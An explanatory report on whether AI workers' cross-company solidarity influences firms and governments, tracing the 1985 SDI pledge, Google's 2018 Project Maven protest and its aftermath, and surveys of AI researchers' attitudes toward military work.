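# Solidarity among AI workers across companies and its effect on firms and governments

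## What a norm of solidarity is and how staff can influence an employer

Since 2018, staff at artificial intelligence companies have repeatedly tried to change what their employers build and whom they build it for. They have signed open letters, resigned publicly, held protests and filed court briefs. Most of the disputes are about whether a company should sell AI to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), and on what terms. In 2018, Google's staff opposed their own company's contract, Project Maven. By 2026, staff were also taking sides in a dispute between the government and a rival of their employer.

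Solidarity here means that staff at one company support staff at another, or support another company's refusal, even when they lose something by it. This is a lot to expect of competitors, because an engineer who supports a rival's refusal of a contract is in effect asking her own employer to turn the contract down too.

People can do this once, during a heated dispute, without a norm. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which many social scientists use, a rule is a social norm in a group when people prefer to follow it on two conditions: they expect most others to follow it, and they believe that others think they should and may disapprove if they don't. An engineer who refuses weapons work out of religious conviction, and would do so even if no one else did, is following a personal moral rule. Under a solidarity norm, an engineer refuses partly because she expects her counterparts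 at other companies to refuse, and because she would lose their respect if she didn't.

A norm becomes professional when members of an occupation hold each other to it regardless of who employs them. A doctor who changes hospitals still has a duty of confidentiality, and a licensing board can punish a breach, whereas AI researchers have no license or licensing board.

Three tests help distinguish a lasting norm from a passing feeling. People at several companies have to share it. They have to follow it even when that means a serious personal sacrifice, such as losing a job, so signing a letter that management already agrees with is little evidence of a norm. And it has to reach people who join later, through institutions (a professional society, a union, a written code) or through sanctions such as colleagues' refusal to work with someone who broke the rule.

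A norm could pass all of these tests and still change nothing outside the profession. A separate test of its effect is whether a company or government acted in a way that is hard to explain without the staff's influence. The timing of a decision isn't enough to show this, because companies also drop contracts for commercial reasons, and a manager who already wanted to end a contract may be glad to let the staff take the credit.

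### Voice, exit and the undercutting problem

Employees who dislike a decision can argue or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice ranges from a question at a staff meeting to a petition or a strike. Exit means resigning or, for a researcher with several offers, turning the job down. Managers listen more to people who could easily leave, but each departure removes someone who could have argued, and the people who care most tend to leave first.

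If voice works and the company turns the contract down, a government that still wants the system will go to the next supplier. This is the undercutting problem, in which one company's refusal achieves little because a rival takes the contract. The company has lost revenue, the staff have used up goodwill, and the system still gets built, perhaps by people with fewer scruples. Solidarity is the obvious remedy, since the refusal holds if the rival's staff refuse too. But each group has to trust the other to refuse, and in a simple game between two companies, refusing alone can be the worst outcome. The staff need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others will refuse and knows that everyone else knows it. A public list of names comes much closer to providing that than private conviction does.

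American universities ran into the problem around 1970. Under pressure from Vietnam War opponents, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cut its official ties to the Draper Laboratory, which did weapons research, and Princeton tightened its restrictions on classified work. According to the historian Sarah Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011), Draper carried on with the same research, and work that Princeton might have done surely went to government facilities or private defense firms. Other universities tried to benefit. In 1970 the president of Northeastern University in Boston, Asa Knowles, told an audience that included Westinghouse and Dow Chemical that firms hiring his students could avoid the "extremist attitudes" they might meet elsewhere. Northeastern's research contracts grew dramatically over the decade. Bridger asks whether the critics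 had only pushed war research farther from anyone who might restrain it.

### Where staff get their power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines why the AI community won several disputes between 2013 and 2019, and whether it would keep winning. Belfield uses "AI community" to mean mainly researchers and engineers, but also graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers. One of the wins did not involve the researchers' own employers. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centers was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons.

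Belfield looked at these cases in two ways. The first treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about how their field works, what counts as evidence and what policy should follow. The nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are the standard example. Such groups persuade best when the issue is new and uncertain, good data exist, and they can reach decision-makers, act early and stay more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers broadly met these conditions in 2020, but he expected their opportunity to persuade to shrink as the terms of debate settled and the subject became more political.

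The other approach treats them as workers who bargain. Bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side for not agreeing, and to bear one's own. Belfield took from the labor-law literature five things that determine it:

- **The product.** AI services need constant upkeep, so a company cannot stockpile them and sit out a dispute. Companies that sell to the public, like Google, also have more to fear from bad publicity than a firm like Palantir, which lives off a few large clients.
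- **The structure of bargaining.** This favored employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what people could say, even after they had left.
- **The way the work gets done.** The companies relied on highly skilled people and could not run on a skeleton crew.
- **The labor market.** Estimates of the world's AI talent ran from about 22,000 people to 300,000, but salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for near-beginners showed that demand exceeded supply.
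- **Commitment to collective action.** In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of technology workers in general.

So four of the five favored the staff. Belfield concluded that their success had rested on a coherent shared culture and scarce talent, and that either could fade. Universities were training more researchers, though demand might grow just as fast. A larger field might also agree on less, because its members would not all have spent years at the same few small conferences.

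Belfield's argument has a gap because he mostly worked backward from successes, and his survey includes campaigns that had the same advantages but no clear win, such as the 2018 letters against technology companies' contracts with US immigration agencies. Culture and scarcity probably help but aren't enough on their own.

In an appendix, Belfield suggests that management and the government thought they were playing a two-player game and discovered a third player, the staff, whose agreement they also needed. That is true inside one company. Google's employees could block Google, but because workers elsewhere could undercut them by taking on the work, blocking the Pentagon would take nearly everyone able to do it. Belfield was also writing near what may have been a high point of AI workers' resistance. Sydney Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, builds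 on his analysis and still sees AI workers as having real political weight, but remarks that their resistance seems to have lessened in recent years.

### The pledge against Star Wars

American scientists had tried a refusal across employers a generation earlier. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large research program that most people called Star Wars. The Pentagon office in charge wanted universities involved, partly for their reputations. James Ionson, who ran its science funding, had claimed that academic participation would add prestige and make Congress more generous. MIT's president, Paul Gray, attacked this in a June 1985 speech, saying "This university will not be so used," as Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported that July.

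The same worry led to the pledge. At Cornell, a postdoctoral researcher, David Wright, and a graduate student, Lisbeth Gronlund, began a campaign in May 1985 and took a petition to the faculty in June. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two petitions later merged. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them. According to the text that the American Physical Society quotes, individual participation would lend an institution's name to a program "of dubious scientific validity".

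The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In the 20 top-ranked departments, 57% of the faculty had signed. The pledge succeeded in gaining broad support, as thousands of people at competing institutions made the same public promise and could see how many others had made it.

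The pledge was much riskier for some scientists than for others. Many of the professors took other military money and could go on doing so, though they ran some risk, since Donald Hicks, a Pentagon undersecretary, had told senators that he did not much want to fund people "outspoken" in rejecting the department's aims. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little say over where their funding came from, and for some of them, Physics Today noted, a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign. So instead of pledging, they wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 1,600 had signed by June 1986, many of them working on SDI itself, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. Their position was much closer than the professors' to that of an engineer at an AI company.

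The program did not run short of scientists. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986), Ionson said that the pledge would have no impact because most signers worked in fields that SDI did not need. He had an interest in saying so, but his office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. Roughly nine in ten applicants would have had to withdraw before any money went unspent. Gronlund herself conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

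Still, the signers were trying to influence Congress more than the laboratories. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*, Kogut said he hoped to slow the program's growth until Congress had time to reconsider. Congress did cut the budget requests year after year. The figures for 1985 to 1987 come from Physics Today's *SDI* (January 1987), and those for 1988 from the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*.

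| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Approved ($ billion) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 1986 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 22% |
| 1987 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 1988 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 32% |

Kogut later wrote, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. The table only modestly supports this claim. Congress had already cut the fiscal 1985 request by a fifth before the pledge existed, since that fiscal year began in October 1984. Congress cut later requests more deeply, though spending still more than doubled between 1985 and 1987, and there were other reasons for the deeper cuts. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, blamed technical, strategic and fiscal troubles and, above all, politics. Richard Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, pointed to sober studies by respected experts and to anger over the administration's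 reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some of that is also scientists' influence, but it came through expert advice, which does not depend on anyone turning down a grant.

The campaign's role is clearer in a smaller change at Cornell. After the campaign spread to the faculty and administration, the university began requiring every SDI proposal to come with a written statement saying that Cornell does not permit classified research and that sponsors may not use its name in publicity. Physics Today presented this requirement as a consequence of the campaign, and Cornell probably would not have acted then without it.

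The case that the refusal became a professional norm is weakest on whether physicists disapproved of colleagues who took SDI money. In a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, 54% called the program a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, yet 77% favored basic laboratory research on it. A physicist who held both views had little reason to shun a colleague who took the money. The older norm of academic freedom also discouraged pressure on colleagues. Jack Ruina shared the concern about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about such pressure. A reply in The Scientist argued that scientists should be free to resist and to tell other scientists that they were resisting, but neither side proposed punishing anyone.

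The American Mathematical Society took up part of the cause. Its members voted, with 57% in favor, to refuse to lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy", as Seth Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. About 7,000 members voted, nearly twice the usual number. The resolution bound the society but left each mathematician free to apply for a grant.

By October 1986 the organizers of the pledge and of the laboratory letter had joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in a public education campaign. The union dated from the Vietnam-era protests at MIT and had passed the habit of protest on to the next generation. The pledge had no prospect of doing the same because it named only one program, and scientists who had taken other Pentagon money before 1985 could go on taking it without breaking the pledge.

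## The 2018 campaign against Project Maven at Google

Like the pledge against Star Wars, the campaign at Google began with one military program. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved a new Pentagon team, Project Maven, and told it to get AI working in the field by the end of the year. The team started with drone video, because American drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. It wanted software that would spot vehicles, buildings and people and label them on the screen. Conger and Cameron reported that the Pentagon wanted the software to recognize up to 38 categories of object in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that broke the story in March 2018.

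The fullest account of the military side is *Project Maven* (2026) by the reporter Katrina Manson, who drew on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's neutrality but says military sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. Manson's central figure is Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor wanted to work with Google above all. He got no reply from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and had no more luck with Google Brain, a Google research group. He ended up with Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers. He wanted algorithms that could recognize objects in drone video, and a sort of Google Earth for war, a map on which operators could see what the algorithms had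 found.

Google Cloud won the Maven contract in September 2017 after a five-month contest with other large technology companies. The contract went through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing firm, and barred press releases without mutual consent. Some of the emails behind the deal appear in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In one, Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team put the total at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon was also speeding up the security certification that Google needed for larger contracts, which Black called "priceless". Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned her colleagues that the contract would be "red meat to the media".

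Google publicly described a modest role. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was providing tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified images, and that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". This left out much of its work with the military. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in California in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and Google engineers kept working with the military to improve it, including its user interface. Kate Conger, one of the two Gizmodo reporters, told the radio program On the Media that the free-software defense was "a little bit of a red herring", because Google had taken millions of dollars and was giving technical support.

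### From an internal post to 4,000 signatures

Some of Google's staff objected from the start. An organizer interviewed under the pseudonym Kim in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Tarnoff, 2018) dated the first dissent to September 2017. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about the contract. Objectors from the cloud division, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere took their concerns to Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, and to the company's human resources and ethics compliance teams. Kim said those two teams dismissed the concerns.

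Early in 2018 a group of engineers in the cloud division went further and refused an assignment to build an "air gap", according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). The feature physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. By one account the company's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, postponed the feature, and by another the engineers only got it scaled down. Sympathetic colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal helped set off the larger protests.

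After trying official channels without success, the objectors described Maven in a post on Google's internal social network. Most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract only in February, five months after Google had signed it. The news spread on an internal mailing list and reached the press about a week later. Gizmodo published its article on March 6. The same day, Fang (2018) reported the arrangement with ECS Federal in *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project*.

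The objectors then helped write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018) reprints the letter, which demands that Google cancel the project immediately, and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The signers also addressed the undercutting problem. They conceded that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, but argued that this made it no less risky for Google, whose business rested on the trust of billions of users. They added that the contract would do lasting damage to Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent".

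About a hundred people signed on the first night, and a thousand had signed within 24 hours. Google happened to hold a company-wide meeting the next day. One woman there said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice she had besides the question she was asking. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being allowed to ask was her voice, and that few companies would permit it. Brin had a point, but almost everyone found the answer tone-deaf, according to Kim, and another five or six hundred people signed that day. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it on April 4, over 4,000 by June 1, and eventually nearly 5,000.

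Most of the organizing was decentralized. One group kept a list of people who had resigned, another followed the press coverage, and a third submitted questions about Maven to every company-wide meeting and got colleagues to vote them to the top. A fourth made jokes about Maven every day on Google's internal meme generator. According to Kim, executives began to use the memes to gauge how much staff were talking about the project. An announcement list for everyone who had signed the letter connected these groups.

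Management responded with meetings, including three two-hour sessions for staff in America, Europe and Asia. Fortune (2018), citing an article in the trade publication Defense One, reported that in April Greene told staff that Google was drafting ethical principles, that it would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, and that she was sorry it had signed the contract without them. Greene had told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million, and they had understood it to be a one-off. The Defense One article badly damaged her case because it quoted a senior defense official describing Maven as a "pathfinder" for further work with Google.

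People outside Google joined the campaign from April. The Tech Workers Coalition, a network of activists from across the industry, started a petition calling on Google to cancel the contract and on the whole industry to refuse to work with the Pentagon. Workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed it. The signers committed themselves "to hold ourselves, each other and the industry accountable", which resembles a professional norm. They were following the example of the Never Again pledge, which more than 3,000 technology workers had signed in December 2016, promising not to build databases that sort people by religion, race or national origin. Kim described the Maven campaign as that pledge "in action".

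In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons, published a letter supporting Google's staff. Casilli's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018) reproduces it. The signers repeated the call to end the contract and also asked Google to keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 700 academics had signed by June 1, according to The Intercept, while Tech Workers Coalition's *When We Organize We Win* (2018) gives a figure of over 1,000. The signers included Terry Winograd of Stanford, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral work. Kim thought the letter put particular pressure on Li, who was also a Stanford professor.

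In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, summarized their reasons, which ranged from the ethics of the project to the company's secrecy about it. Tarnoff puts the number at "dozens" in the introduction to the interview, but reports from the time agree on about a dozen. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose own work would have supported later stages of Maven, was among those who quit. She told Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google’s Civil War*, that it felt like a betrayal for Google to pose as a happy organizer of information while taking steps toward "killer drones".

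On Friday, June 1, Greene told the cloud division's weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The announcement surprised the organizers. Some had begun to lose heart, Kim said, because they could see little progress after months of work.

### The AI Principles and the JEDI bid

Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven objectives and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons, along with any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and any technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said it would continue working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training,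 recruitment, and search and rescue. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Fortune, 2026).

So the staff and the academics got part of what they wanted.

| Demand | Who made it | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| End the Maven contract | Staff (immediately) and academics | Worked until March 2019 and did not renew |
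| Never build warfare technology, and hold contractors to the same rule | Staff | Ruled out AI for weapons, but continued other military work |
| Keep users' personal data out of military operations | Academics | Ruled out only surveillance that violates international norms |
| Support a ban on autonomous weapons | Academics | Made no such commitment in the principles |

Much in the principles depended on the words "principal purpose". Software that labels objects in drone video helps someone decide where to strike, but Google could argue that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. The principles left Google to judge such cases itself. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, Castelino (2018) doubted that they would be enough to stop the company from taking on another project like Maven.

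In October Google announced that it would not bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion to run much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Black had linked Maven to this contract in her emails, and the Tech Workers Coalition had petitioned Amazon, IBM and Google not to compete for it. Google said it was not bidding because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and because it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required.

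Google's ethical reason for withdrawing looks weaker beside the rest of its statement. A representative said that if the Pentagon had divided the contract among several suppliers, "we would have submitted a compelling solution for portions of it" (*Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review). The same story reported that competitors thought Amazon had an advantage, so Google may have been giving up a contest that it expected to lose. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why the company had waited until four days before the deadline to raise its principles.

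The staff may have had more influence through the certifications. Bloomberg reported that Google might have struggled to win parts of JEDI without an air gap, which the Group of Nine had refused to build. But it also reported that the air gap was not very hard to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers. The campaign probably contributed to the withdrawal, but it's hard to say that Google would have bid without the campaign.

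### Why Google gave way

The case is much stronger for Maven. Greene said at the June 1 meeting that Google would not take on Maven if it were deciding now, because the backlash had been "terrible for the company", according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). In the same report, she added that Google had taken it on when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) noted that Gizmodo's sources were three people who were at the meeting. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) similarly wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company was hoping to head off a rebellion.

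Greene also had strong commercial reasons to continue. Government sales were central to her strategy, Black expected the program to grow more than tenfold, and the Pentagon had put another $100 million into it a month after the story broke. The usual alternative explanation, that a company was privately glad to drop a disappointing contract, therefore doesn't fit this case.

Pichai played down the staff's role. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a New York Times conference later that year, adding that he had listened to the people actually working on AI. Those people were also staff, and Wakabayashi and Shane reported that many of Google's top AI researchers worried that Maven was a first step toward advanced weapons. If Pichai was right, a smaller group whom Google would have found much harder to replace had more influence than the 4,000 signers, who were about 5% of its full-time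 employees. That fits Belfield's view that scarce talent was a main source of the staff's power.

Google had already built much of what employees needed to turn that power into a decision. It had tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards, and a weekly meeting at which anyone could question the founders. Beatrice Nolan reports that Google has since closed many of the lists and boards. Staff in Dublin, Zurich and Montreal could follow the same argument and sign the same letter. The workforce was international, and some signers came from countries where American forces had fought. In May, a New York Times opinion piece argued that Maven served American national security, but according to Kim it had little effect inside the company.

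Leaks then made it difficult for managers to reassure anyone. The clearest example is Greene's figure of $9 million, which was wrong. On June 8 she admitted this in an internal email, writing that she had not always had accurate information. She said she had put off correcting the figure because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". By then staff had read in the press that Google expected far more. In Kim's view, this loss of trust hurt the leadership as much as anything else the campaign did.

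The staff's influence is hard to separate from that of the press and the academics, since Greene's "backlash" covered all three. But the reporters depended on staff for the story, and the academics wrote in support of a protest already under way. The last big leak, the sales emails that The Intercept published on May 31, probably mattered less than its timing suggests. Greene had promised the principles in April, and before the emails came out Google had already told The New York Times that the principles would rule out using AI in weaponry.

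Recruitment is the weakest part of the explanation. The signers warned about it and executives had reason to fear it, but a dozen departures did no visible damage to a company with about 80,000 full-time employees. More employees might have left, or candidates might have turned down offers, but that risk is difficult to measure. Giving in, however, cost Google little. Conger told PBS News Hour that about $15 million was not much money for Google, and that the contract was valuable as a "foot in the door" for much larger ones. Google could end most of the bad publicity and keep many of those opportunities by letting the contract lapse and continuing to bid for other military work.

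### What Google went on doing

Google's withdrawal from Maven was only partial. It kept working on the project until the contract ended, while its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company. Walker described the handover as consistent with the AI Principles. Many people who signed the letter would have disagreed, since they had asked for a rule that also bound Google's contractors.

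After Google's involvement ended, another company maintained the algorithms for the Maven team until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped the work, according to Kraus.

After Google's announcement, more than a dozen large defense firms approached the Pentagon and offered to take over, current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity. This kind of undercutting is harder for workers to prevent than undercutting by a rival AI company. Engineers at Microsoft or Amazon might have joined a refusal, and some did protest other contracts over the following months, but people who had chosen careers at defense firms had no similar reason to refuse. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said that the department would go ahead even with less capable experts, and that the product would be worse and might put soldiers in danger.

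Still, the protest changed the Pentagon's behavior. In an internal June 28 memo to roughly 50 officials, the author warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative" and had to win the "hearts and minds" of key supporters. The department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group of technology executives and other experts, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* describes this as an effort to encourage AI experts to support military programs. Officials also set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and gave it humanitarian projects first, though they would probably have wanted a central AI office anyway.

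The Maven dispute also had a less visible effect on Pentagon policy, which may have mattered more. The policy did not ban autonomous weapons but required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without defining the phrase. The Trump administration feared that military engineers were reluctant to build autonomy into their designs, and had been discussing how to make the policy clearer to them. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the dispute halted that discussion, at least temporarily, while officials tried to win over the Defense Innovation Board first. The staff therefore influenced the timing and presentation of the policy, but not its direction.

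### What became of Maven

Maven's early technology worked poorly. In its first field test, in Somalia, the labels flickered on and off because the software processed each video frame separately, and the operators soon disconnected it. They later resumed using it with help from a contractor who worked alongside them, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. Even then, more than half its detections were wrong.

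When Google left, Cukor called Palantir, a data analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and flew out to ask it to build the display he had wanted from Google. Over about six months, Palantir developed a pilot in competition with other companies, which became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". The Google employees' success had unintentionally created an opening for a company with far fewer qualms about war.

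One member of the Maven team blames Google's resistance for delaying the project and, as a result, for ten civilian deaths. A drone strike killed the ten in 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul. The military had not used Maven in that strike, and he wrote on LinkedIn that they would have been alive if the project had not been delayed. Little evidence supports this. Google's algorithms stayed in use after the company left, and Palantir was already working on the new display in 2018. Losing Google may have delayed the project by months, but nobody can say whether a more mature Maven would have prevented the strike.

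The war in Ukraine gave the system its first large test. From 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find possible Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a deliberately vague term. The corps sent as many as 267 in one day. By 2026 every American combatant command and all the armed services were using the Maven Smart System. NATO bought its own version from Palantir in 2025.

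Besides labeling drone video, the system now combines drone and satellite images with other intelligence on one screen, helps operators identify targets and matches targets with weapons. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that American forces were using it in the war with Iran, together with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The US military said at the time that it had hit more than 12,000 targets, a thousand of them in the first 24 hours. Manson cautioned that AI was not necessarily responsible for that pace, but the command in charge has said that AI tools cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Maven's software also reportedly supported the capture of Venezuela's president earlier that year.

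This confirms a fear that Google's staff expressed in 2018. Greene had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, and they replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with both. Officials said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson concludes from her reporting that targeting was the intention from the start.

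When Manson studied Maven in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points at which a person took part in the cycle that can end in a strike. The software was replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still makes the final decision to strike, but one officer described approving the algorithm's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps in the early work for Ukraine, agrees that Maven is a weapons system and expects that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

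## What AI researchers say about military work

About 5% of Google's full-time staff signed the Maven letter. The rest may have agreed without signing, disagreed or never read it. Between 2019 and 2021, three research teams surveyed wider groups of AI researchers and engineers. Their results help show whether the campaign was based on a norm that much of the field shared.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 524 replied, a response rate of 17% (Zhang et al., 2021). Of these, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Only 20% strongly opposed work on military surveillance, and 6% work on military logistics. Most respondents, then, did not strongly oppose military work in general.

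Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's withdrawal from Maven, and 59% supported it. Maven's software labeled objects in drone video, which is closer to surveillance than to an autonomous weapon, and 20% of respondents strongly opposed surveillance work. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from wording, since the 20% excludes people who mildly opposed such work. But some respondents may have backed Google's staff without fully sharing their objection, which would be a weak form of solidarity because they gave up nothing.

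The researchers had little trust in the US military to develop AI in the public's interest. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), their average rating was 0.73, compared with 1.56 among the American public. Many of the researchers were not American, which probably explains some of the difference.

A few months later the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, put similar questions to people in industry. The title of its report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), quotes two respondents' reasons for and against doing Pentagon work. Between March and May 2020 CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies and got 160 replies. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon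 funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 who read about predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief in the United States, 18 (86%) were willing to work on the project. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 8 (42%) were willing, though with a group that small the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Still, average willingness was significantly higher for the humanitarian projects than for the battlefield ones. Whether the project served the United States alone or its allies too made no significant difference.

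The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and its Office of Net Assessment paid the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, to run a larger survey, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*. They commissioned it because employee activism had "directly affected" the department, according to Ryseff's *Study Recruitment Plan*. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* covers engineers and other technical staff at technology companies and defense contractors, as well as graduates of top computer science departments. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to a later CSET comparison of the two surveys. At the three Silicon Valley companies in the sample, about a third were uncomfortable with lethal uses, as Edwards (2022)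 reported in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Aiken and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2019 | March–May 2020 | December 2020–April 2021 |
| Who | Authors at machine learning conferences | People with AI skills at US AI companies | Technology company staff, computer science graduates, defense contractor staff |
| Replies | 524 (17%) | 160 (4%) | 1,178 (1.1%) |
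| Measure | Opposition to the work | Willingness to do it | Comfort with the use |
| Most disputed use | Lethal autonomous weapons: 58% strongly opposed | Headsets for US soldiers: 42% willing | Unsupervised lethal force: 71% uncomfortable |

### Why the answers differ

Headlines about the CSET survey seemed to contradict Zhang's results. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) contrasted the survey's findings with the protest over Maven and with a complaint from Brian Schimpf, who runs the defense technology company Anduril, that Silicon Valley believed "the military shouldn’t have these technologies". Aiken and colleagues also concluded that their findings cast doubt on the idea of widespread unwillingness to do defense work.

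The surveys disagree mostly because they asked about different end uses. The CSET survey asked how familiar people were with the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons, but not whether they would work on them. The nearest thing to a weapon among its hypothetical contracts was a headset for a human soldier, and willingness to work on it was about half that for weather prediction. The two surveys that asked for views on AI that kills without supervision, the use that matters most to campaigners, got similar answers. A large majority of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with it, much as Zhang's conference authors had been.

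The questions also differed. Zhang's respondents said whether researchers should do the work, CSET's whether they would do it themselves, and RAND's whether they were comfortable with the military using the result. A person can be comfortable with a military system and still not want to build it for reasons that have little to do with ethics, such as the paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing that CSET's respondents often cited.

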